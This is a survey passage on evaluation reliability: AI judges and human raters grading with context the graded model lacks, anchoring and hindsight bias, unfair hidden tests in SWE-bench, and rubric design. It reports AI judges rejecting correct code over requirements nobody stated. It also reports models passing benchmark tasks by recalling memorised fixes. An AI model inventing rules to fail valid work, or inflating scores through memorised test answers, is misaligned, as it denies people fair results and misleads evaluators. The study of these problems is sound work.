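The evidence for the harmful half of this explanation comes from one collection of news summaries and one judge, which is no longer among the strongest models. Kumar and colleagues predicted in advance that the reference would do harm, which makes that result more credible, but their test with single-answer questions was an exploratory follow-up. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because a separate model matched the judge's complaints to sentences in the summaries. A second model that repeated some of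 this matching was stricter, but about equally so whether or not the judge had seen the article, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual figures.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, studied more judges and found a related problem they call solution fixation, in which judges favour answers that resemble the reference and penalize valid ones that differ. To test this, they had an AI model rewrite answers to resemble the reference more closely. For creative writing, this raised the score by at least half a point in 19% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge. Scores for unaltered writing rose by that much in 4% to 19% of cases.

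The same thing happened in mathematics, where the judge had to find a mistake in a solution to an Olympiad problem. After the rewriting, the judge QwQ-32B failed to find 47% of the mistakes it had found before, compared with 11% when the solutions were unaltered.

These experiments mostly measured how much an answer gains by resembling the reference, rather than how much a valid alternative loses by differing from it. The two effects are equivalent when a judge chooses between answers, because an unearned advantage for one is a disadvantage for the other, but they may differ when a judge scores each answer separately.

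When Li and colleagues left the answers unaltered, a reference still helped all six judges identify the better answer in a pair, raising their accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The test covered 12 kinds of task, including open-ended questions, so a reference does not always do harm when several answers are acceptable. The harm that Kumar and colleagues found may be worst when a judge has to check every sentence for support.

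### Giving the judge the wrong document, or too little

Information that belongs to a different task can do more harm than no information. In another of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used answers that AI systems had based on retrieved passages. Without the passages, the judge made an average of 12.4 false complaints about each error-free answer. With the right passages it made 7.5, but with passages from another question it made 20.9. (These counts are high partly because the judge read each answer three times, and the researchers kept every complaint.)

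The wrong passages also increased the share of real errors that the judge found, from 61% to 76%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged more of the text overall, and some of the extra flags landed on real errors by chance. Someone who measured only the share of errors caught would have concluded that the wrong passages helped.

A similar accident could happen with notes about users. If a developer's system attached one customer's preferences to another customer's request, the judge might mark down a good answer for not following those preferences. The experiment didn't test personal notes, but it showed that a judge can treat an irrelevant document as relevant.

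Withholding everything from the judge doesn't work either. The false-accusation rate for news summaries was 80% when the judge didn't see the article. A stronger judge did not make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues asked three judges whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The worst judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.775 when shown the document, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much per word as the cheapest.

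A judge that knows too little can also make a model's work worse. Kumar and colleagues gave two small models instructions with requirements that a program could check. An AI judge then commented on the answers without seeing the instructions, and the models revised their work. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%. In a less extreme test, where the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements, it did nearly as much damage.

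### Judges that invent a requirement

An AI judge can also mark down an answer for breaking a rule that appears nowhere, even in the judge's instructions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five AI models over 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The models read the task and the code and decided whether the code met the requirement, without running tests.

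GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and 36% on a second set, MBPP. When Jin and Chen also asked it to explain each rejection and fix the code, these figures rose to 73% and 88%. GPT-4o also became stricter about faulty programs, and the number it accepted on HumanEval fell from four to none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs rose less, from 26% to 36%.

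The researchers sorted the models' explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 589 of them (about 14%), the main complaint was that the program broke a requirement nobody had stated. In almost half, it was that the program's logic was wrong. Other rejections were based on a misreading of the task or on supposed errors at the boundaries of the permitted values.

Some of these rejections may be more reasonable than they look. The code counted as "correct" because it was the benchmark's own solution, but a one-sentence task can be read in more than one way. A reviewer might reasonably ask what the program should do with an empty list. But that would be a reason to criticize the task description, and the reviewer failed the program instead.

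The reviewers in these experiments saw the same task description that a programmer would have had, so they had no hidden context. But a model that loses marks over an invented requirement cannot distinguish it from a hidden one. Giving the grader and the model the same information would not fix this, because they already had the same information.

Kumar and colleagues found a possible example of a judge inventing its own reference answer. Without background material, the judge rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers think seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare the given answer with it. The instructions were also worded differently in the two versions, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer would cause the same problem as one given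 a bad reference.

### Can an AI judge ignore what it has seen?

A developer could leave the extra information in and tell the judge to ignore it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with earlier grades. Eight AI judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the judge also saw a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose the previous score at random, always below the pass mark of 4.

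Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. The drop was only 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. The note also mentioned a revision and the attempt number, so some of the drop may have come from those rather than from the score it contained.

The judges didn't know that the scores were random. If an earlier grader really had given a text 2 out of 5, a later one could reasonably suspect a fault that is easy to miss and score the text lower. The drop is still a problem for a developer who wants a second opinion, because the second judge is partly repeating the first.

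Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard any earlier scores and judge only by the criteria. On the single summary they tested, the note lowered the score by 0.43 points without this warning and by 0.46 with it. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but seeing an earlier score still made the judge harsher. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

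The warning worked better on real business data, where GPT-4.1 had to decide whether messaging campaigns followed the rules. In 219 cases, the researchers gave it a wrong label as the earlier verdict, which reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The sample was small, though, so the wrong label could still plausibly raise or lower accuracy by up to about five points.

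In a further 222 cases, an earlier AI system had made a mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11% when it could. With the warning, it corrected 30% without the label and 23% with it, so seeing the label still led to fewer corrections. A warning is easy to add and sometimes helps, but a developer would need to test it on the particular task before relying on it.

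The closest evidence on what happens when a grader is shown how things turned out, rather than an earlier grade, comes from tests of hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes one among its tests of 20 models. Each model read an estimate by independent evaluators, expressed in words, and had to assess it. In one version, the model also learned the true value, which the evaluators had not known.

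All 20 models moved towards the true value when they knew it. The average bias was 0.33 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum), and individual models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. The task is quite similar to the grader's, because the model had to judge the view of someone who knew less. But these models are now old, and Malberg and colleagues generated the business scenarios automatically from templates.

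Newer models did much better on a different test. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ran at two levels of effort. The models first estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. In separate conversations, they learned the outcome but had to ignore it and predict from the situation alone.

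People in this position usually raise their estimates, as Fischhoff's students did by 9.2 points, but the models slightly lowered theirs. By Jhang's statistical limits, the average drop was at least 0.3 points in all four configurations and at least 2.4 points for Gemini at high effort. The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang could not establish the cause. The situations came from a public dataset, so the models might also have seen them in training.

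The instruction to ignore the outcome lowered some models' estimates. When Jhang left it out but still asked for a prediction from before the event, Claude's estimates were 3.9 points higher, and Gemini's at high effort were 0.9 points higher.

The two hindsight tests used different tasks, so together they don't show progress since 2024. Malberg and colleagues asked models to assess other people's estimates, which is closer to grading. Jhang asked models to make their own estimates, and only that test has a result for recent models.

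Neither test asked a model to rate a decision, so neither can tell us whether AI judges also have outcome bias.

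## How often do coding tests demand things the task never stated?

Automatic tests grade much of the code that AI models write. A test runs the code and checks the result, which avoids the bias that a bad outcome can cause in a human grader. But the programmer who writes a test often already has a solution, and may unknowingly make the test require details of that solution. Experienced engineers have counted how often this happened in one widely used benchmark.

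### How a bug report becomes an exam question

That benchmark is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a code change, or patch, usually with new tests to show that it works. If the maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the project.

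SWE-bench gives a model the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the original fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, which should show whether the model has solved the problem. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that nothing else has broken. The edited code has to pass all of these tests.

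Hidden tests can be fair. One issue reported that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test checks that the function now handles that expression, so anyone who fixes the reported bug will pass. Hidden tests become unfair when they also depend on choices the original programmer made while writing the fix, or on a discussion not recorded in the issue.

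### The 2024 review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to find unfair problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. They judged whether the issue left out so much that testing anyone on it would be unfair, and whether the tests for the fix would reject valid solutions. They rated each on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant a minor fault at most, and 2 and 3 meant that the problem should be removed. Three developers rated each problem separately, and OpenAI kept the harshest rating.

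By this standard, 38.3% of the problems had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems for these or other faults, and chose 500 of the rest to form a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

Those shares are probably too high, as OpenAI acknowledges, because an objection from any one of three developers was enough to reject a problem. OpenAI used this rule because it preferred losing some good problems to keeping bad ones. If each developer independently objected to the tests in 27% of problems, at least one of the three would object in 61%.

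Some of the discarded problems were clearly hopeless. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably have made the option work. The original fix instead left it ignored and warned users that it would be removed. The hidden test requires that exact warning, including the version in which the option would disappear. The programmers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model never sees.

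OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the cleaned one. The cleaned benchmark had a larger share of easy problems, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the review had removed problems that nobody could solve.

### The 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI coding ability. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the resulting audit of the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

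The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Most involved what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which insist on a particular implementation detail and so reject code that does the job another way. Others involved wide tests, which check for extra functionality that the issue never described. The counts and the last column of this table follow from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems | Number of problems | Share of all 500 problems |
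|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the sample was bound to contain many. If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the 500 problems have serious faults. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362, and a test that requires one function name is unfair even if o3 happened to choose that name.

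Even 16.4% is well above an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. A small check by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, also seems to support a lower figure. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to look at 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

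The METR sample was small and not random. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was any good, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests would reject a correct solution. The two results are compatible, because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong. METR's result suggests that many of the patches that failed the benchmark deserved to fail.

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with fuller task statements. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This estimate covers the whole public set, because an automated filter screened every task and flagged 286 for closer review. In those reviews, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged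 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. The remainder covers overly strict tests, omitted requirements and misleading task descriptions, so somewhat under a quarter is a fair guess for hidden demands alone.

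Outsiders can't easily use these findings to correct a model's score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an "audit trail" of the details that the tests require but the task doesn't state, and, if the benchmark has a cleaner subset, with a second score on that subset. A company choosing a coding tool could then see how much of a model's lead came from the doubtful problems.

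### How a working fix fails

One of the audited problems, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user who reported this gave a short example and wanted the diagram to say "a : String".

The original programmer's solution included a new function named get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the tests import the function by name. If no function has that name, the test file stops with an error at the import line, before checking any diagrams. A model could produce the diagram the user wanted and still fail because it gave its function another name. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess the name, but a correct fix doesn't need it.

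The task in sympy-18199 leaves out a whole set of requirements. The issue concerns a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. In the user's example, n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, so the function should have returned 0.

A model can fix that with a small change. But the original programmer's patch also fixed two other issues and made the function work for composite values of p (products of smaller numbers, such as 15). The tests cover all three issues, and the model is told only about the one involving zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

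These two failures need different fixes. Adding the function name to the task or testing the diagrams directly could fix pylint-4551. For sympy-18199, the benchmark would have to include the other two issues or drop their tests. A better programmer would not help much in either case, because the missing information is in neither the issue nor the old code.

### When memory supplies the missing detail

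A model did pass a third problem of this kind, django-14725. Its tests require a new parameter named edit_only in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the issue does not explicitly ask for it. While working on the problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an edit_only parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 had introduced it, but GPT-5.2 was editing code from before that release. OpenAI concludes that the model knew about the parameter from Django's release notes.

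The name edit_only is a case fact, so a model can't work it out from its grades on other problems. But the original patches, tests and release notes are public, so the grader's hidden context may be in the model's training data.

OpenAI tested whether models remembered the benchmark's problems by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. GPT-5 had the answers and could take up to 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to reproduce details of the issue and the code that fixed it. The published examples are the most striking ones, so they don't show how many problems the models remembered.

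GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, but OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they had the details that the issue left out.

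Remembering the answers helps on any exam, but it helps much more when the tests have hidden requirements, because skill can't replace memory. Suppose two models can each write a working fix for all 500 problems, but 80 of the problems require a name that the issue never gives. If the first model remembers none of the names and guesses none correctly, it scores 84%. If the second remembers half of them, it scores 92%. Both would score 100% on a fair benchmark.

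Memory of benchmark problems is worse for a ranking than ordinary luck because it repeatedly helps the same model, while luck should roughly even out over many problems. It also ranks a developer who carefully keeps those problems out of the training data below one who doesn't bother.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

A maintainer who reads a patch can see that a differently named function does the same job, and can also notice faults that the tests miss. In its main experiment, METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. The main analysis used only the patches that had passed the automatic tests.

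METR also included 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers knew some patches were by humans, but METR did not tell them which ones. The projects had already merged all 47, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

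Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. The same benchmark can therefore be too strict, failing a good patch over an unnecessary function name, and too lenient, passing a patch that maintainers would reject.

METR's experiment shows that passing the tests overstated how useful the models' patches were as submitted. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The results don't show how today's models would do.

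The 68% acceptance rate also matters for hidden context because the maintainers rejected nearly a third of real fixes by people who had worked with the project. Standards may have changed since, or another reviewer might have accepted them. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. But when an AI model fails on a finishing touch, it may have missed a project rule or only one maintainer's preference.

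### A benchmark built on unstated demands

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The model gets a short description of the work and the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and is supposed to infer the rest, as a human contributor would.

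The grading is designed to avoid the fault in pylint-4551. Where a task has many valid solutions, an AI model can adapt the tests to the function names and error messages that the answering model chose, and then run them as usual. Each task's author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference answer. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Lu and colleagues count a test as unfair only if it requires behaviour that is in neither the instructions nor the existing code.

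Many of the criteria are unstated on purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) lists reusing what the project already has, following its conventions, and writing tests that would catch a bug as typical examples. The new version puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements a model should be able to infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both.

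Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in Cognition's launch results, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. No other model reached 30%. Both leaders had scored above 53% on the previous version of the benchmark, but the new version also has larger tasks and criteria that are stricter in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure how badly models handle unstated requirements.

Like Cognition, Snorkel AI tests for unstated requirements. Its *Senior SWE-Bench* gives models instructions that read like ordinary messages, and can check whether the models follow important project practices that the instructions leave out.

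### Is it fair to expect a model to follow unwritten conventions?

Testing for an unstated convention is fair if the code the model received shows the convention clearly enough. If every function in a project reports errors the same way, a new function that does it differently will annoy the maintainers. A competent engineer would have read a few nearby functions before writing it. The model can do the same, so it doesn't need earlier grades to learn the rule.

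The details in the three SWE-bench cases were different. The original fixes introduced the names get_annotation and edit_only, so the model could not have learned them as conventions by reading the older code it received. A useful first check for any unstated demand is therefore whether the thing it refers to existed before the fix.

Tests of thoroughness are harder to separate from overly wide tests, because both require more than the user mentioned. In Cognition's example, the second bug is the same as the reported one, a careful reader of the code can find it, and the user would obviously want it fixed. Requiring that fix is fair because it follows from the purpose of the request. In sympy-18199, the issue described a missing zero, and nothing in it suggested that the user also needed support for composite numbers. That requirement was unfair because it came from other requests addressed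 in the same patch.

One of Lu and colleagues' own examples is a borderline case of an unstated requirement. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, the long ones would be split in two. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the whole solution got zero.

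The criticism seems right, because the instructions asked for all warnings to go through the new function, and a careful engineer could see why that mattered. The penalty is more debatable. The function did not exist yet, so no existing code could have shown how to call it, although similar functions might have offered a hint. In an actual project, the maintainer would probably have left a comment and merged the patch after a five-minute fix, but here it got a zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't run.

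Cognition also reports that in 80% of the new tasks, its reference answer differs from the patch the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle cases that the original missed. This makes the reference more correct, but it also means the original patches might not get full marks, much as METR's maintainers turned down patches that their own projects had accepted.

The curse of knowledge makes it hard for maintainers to judge how visible their conventions are. Someone who has worked on a project for years may find a rule obvious even if it appears in only three of 400 files. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI tried to address this by giving its AI investigators the project's code, so they could distinguish gaps that nearby code would fill from requirements that were really missing.

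Another way to find out is to give a competent outside engineer the task and the code, but not the grading criteria. Cognition's researchers did this for a random subset of the original FrontierCode tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair. If most outsiders miss a convention, the code probably shows it less clearly than the maintainer thinks.

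## What are raters and AI graders told that the model is not?

An outside engineer can search the code for a maintainer's conventions, but most requests to a chatbot come with nothing comparable to search. The grader therefore has to decide what the user probably wanted and how much to mark down an answer based on a different guess. Some developers give their graders rules for this, while others leave it to the graders' judgment or to whoever writes the rubric.

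### Instructions for human raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes part of the instructions OpenAI gave to raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters saw a user's request and several answers, scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Customers wrote about four-fifths of the requests in the reward model's training data, so the raters usually knew no more about the user than the model did.

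The raters still had to guess what the user wanted. OpenAI told them to favour answers to the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. If a request was too confusing, a good answer could ask for clarification. Good answers also avoided assuming extra context unless the task called for it. For example, a reply to an email shouldn't say that the user can't come this time but is free next weekend if the user never said so, but an email to Socrates can make up such details because the task calls for invention.

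That rule applies to the answers, and the published excerpt has no equivalent for the raters. A rater could follow every instruction in it and still fail the almond cake answer because she imagined a guest with an allergy. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a sensible way to judge quality, but a rater with a nut allergy would prefer the fruit salad because of an allergy the model was never told about.

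DeepMind wrote more specific rules for its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 of them. One forbids assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support, and another allows for clarifying questions when the user is unclear. In one task, raters saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, then judged whether they had succeeded.

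In the other task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best next line. If Sparrow had based an answer on a web search, they also saw the passage it had used, so they could check the answer against it. A model also wrote the user's lines, and raters chose the best of those too. When one of these invented users asked something vague, there was no real intention for the raters to discover.

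DeepMind trained its raters with worked examples and used data only from those who passed a comprehension check. Even so, these raters agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time.

A more recent example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA. Its raters see a request and two answers, and may search the web to check facts, which can give them information the model didn't have. This is harmless when the model made an error it could have avoided, but less fair when the fact is newer than the model's training data. Raters must also justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, so a reviewer could catch a rater who openly assumes an allergy. However, the Dutch medical supervisors' comments show how easily something can influence a score without appearing in the written reasons.

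Developers often give expert raters less guidance. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who collect expert judgments often feel that it isn't their place to tell the experts what to consider. They expect the reward model to learn the experts' standards from their choices. Those standards are then unwritten standing rules, which can work if the experts share them.

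*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters with the same values can still disagree about what a word like "helpful" means. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty, and treating frequent use of that option as a sign that the items or criteria may be unclear. A rater who doesn't know whether the guests in a prompt have allergies could then say so instead of guessing and grading on the guess.

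These sources are weak evidence of current practice. InstructGPT and Sparrow date from 2022, and HelpSteer3 is a dataset for researchers. The leading laboratories don't seem to publish the full instructions their raters follow today. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish documents about how their models should behave, but these don't settle what a rater should do when she knows something the model didn't.

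### How much disagreement comes from vague requests?

If raters fill gaps in a request with their own assumptions, they should sometimes disagree because they assumed different things. Zhang and colleagues found that underspecified requests play a part in about a fifth of disagreements. They studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, allowing several for each.

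| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

(Two other causes each came up in 5% of cases or fewer.)

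Disagreements involving an underspecified request make up roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. OpenAI's contractors marked about 8% of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous, but that figure includes vague requests where raters agreed about the answers.

These numbers are rough. The researchers sorted the causes by hand, from at most 150 disagreements in each dataset, and agreed only moderately on which causes applied. The percentages also exclude cases where every rater made the same unstated assumption, because these produced no disagreement. The true share of grades that depend on a guess could be well above 8%.

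Better instructions would remove only some of the disagreement between raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, from signal, which reflects raters' different beliefs and experiences. Developers should fix the noise and record the signal. Vague requests produce some of both. If a developer tells raters to accept any reasonable reading of a request, raters who had split over the reading might then agree, but they can't learn from any guideline which reading the user had in mind.

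A majority vote doesn't solve this either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups can read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. The vote will then keep favouring the most common reading among the raters, who may not resemble the users.

### How an expectation becomes a scored line

A rubric lists expectations that the grader can see but the model may not. Suppose a caterer writes the dessert request for a benchmark. She thinks any competent host would consider allergies, so she adds a criterion, worth 4 points, that the answer should name common allergens in the dessert. The AI judge receives her request, the model's answer and this criterion, but the model receives only the request. If the model suggests almond cake without mentioning nuts, it loses the 4 points.

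Her criterion is probably fair, because the advice would be useful at almost any dinner. If she had been thinking of a particular guest, she might have written that the dessert should contain no nuts. The two criteria would look equally professional, but the second depends on a case fact.

The person who writes the rubric often wrote the request too. For *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, one expert drafted both, then two others reviewed them. Most of the requests were deliberately open. The researchers labeled 55 of the 101 as leaving one or two factors unspecified and another 17 as leaving out at least three. In one request from the vaguest group, someone who wants a new career with strong future growth asks what to consider. The curse of knowledge is a particular risk when the same expert writes both such a request and its rubric.

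Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, tries to work out what the user wants before anyone writes criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's experts first read several models' answers, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing a Spanish article about economics. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The restatement is used to write the rubric and isn't shown to the model, but the model can see how good the user's Spanish is, so it can reasonably be expected to pitch its help at that level.

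The experts then test each criterion on an AI judge. They grade an answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion said that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so the experts defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. The extra detail made the grading more reasonable in this case, but clarifying criteria only for the judge can also make a rubric drift away from its request, because the model still has only the original wording.

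How much one unfair criterion matters depends on the scoring. The rubrics in Mehta and colleagues' dataset have a median of 19 criteria, and a model passes a benchmark task only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only 38% of tasks with 19 criteria. The best model in their results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the benchmark. If one criterion is impossible to guess, every model fails the task. In training, the researchers use the share of criteria met as the reward, so one unfair criterion out of 19 lowers the reward by only about five percentage points.

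*LifeSearch* has several safeguards against unfair criteria. It used an AI model to filter out requests with too little context, and the experts who rewrote the remaining requests had to keep the intended requirements explicit. Criteria that name particular examples are optional unless the user asked for those examples. *LifeSearch* also checked tasks with unusually low scores for flaws, which is a good way to find impossible demands. However, it tightened tasks that proved too easy, which could introduce new hidden demands if the rubric became stricter but the request didn't change.

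### Rubrics written by AI

Experts are expensive, so developers increasingly have AI models write rubrics. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the AI writer sees only the instruction that the answering model received. It may keep a criterion only if the criterion follows from the instruction or the type of task, and if substantially different good answers could meet it. The AI writer can still imagine a requirement, but it can't copy one from a document that the answering model never saw.

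*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also gives the writer a sample answer, and the writer could turn accidental features of that answer into requirements. One of the paper's prompts tells the AI to act as an expert with more than 15 years in the field, who can tell a textbook answer from "how we actually do it in practice". This may produce more demanding criteria, some of which a good answer should meet. But the criteria may also draw on professional habits, which a user's request tends to leave out.

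Rubrics can also gain criteria after experts have seen some work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns criteria from experts' comments on drafts. An AI judge compared the learned rubrics with reference rubrics in six fields. The learned rubrics covered more of the important criteria than the initial rubrics in five fields and no fewer in the sixth, but on average they contained slightly more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate.

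Adding detail to the criteria can make an AI judge agree less with human graders. When Sharma and colleagues had an AI model expand their experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement fell sharply, from 0.76 to 0.56 for one system's answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Short examples in the criteria had raised agreement slightly.

Sometimes, though, a judge needs information the model wasn't given. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) argues that no judge can fairly apply a criterion based on a native speaker's knowledge unless the criterion spells that knowledge out. Human experts and AI judges disagreed systematically on criteria of this kind. Spelling out the knowledge helps the judge without giving the model any more information. This is fair if a model answering in Arabic should get the custom in question right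 without being told about it, and often it should.

The judge usually has to accept the finished rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the judge scores a report against one criterion at a time and must not introduce others. This should discourage the invented requirements that Jin and Chen found in AI code reviews, but a judge that follows its instructions will also enforce any unreasonable demand in the rubric.

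*MetaRubric* (2026) also limits the judge's evidence. If a task is supposed to rely on supplied documents, the judge may use only those documents. Otherwise, it may use the request and reliable general knowledge where the task permits. The judge therefore can't fail an answer for contradicting a source that the task excluded, but it still has to score every criterion, including any that the request gave no reason to expect.

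### Do models fail implicit criteria more often?

Several datasets label their criteria as implicit or explicit, but their main results don't show whether models meet one kind more often than the other.

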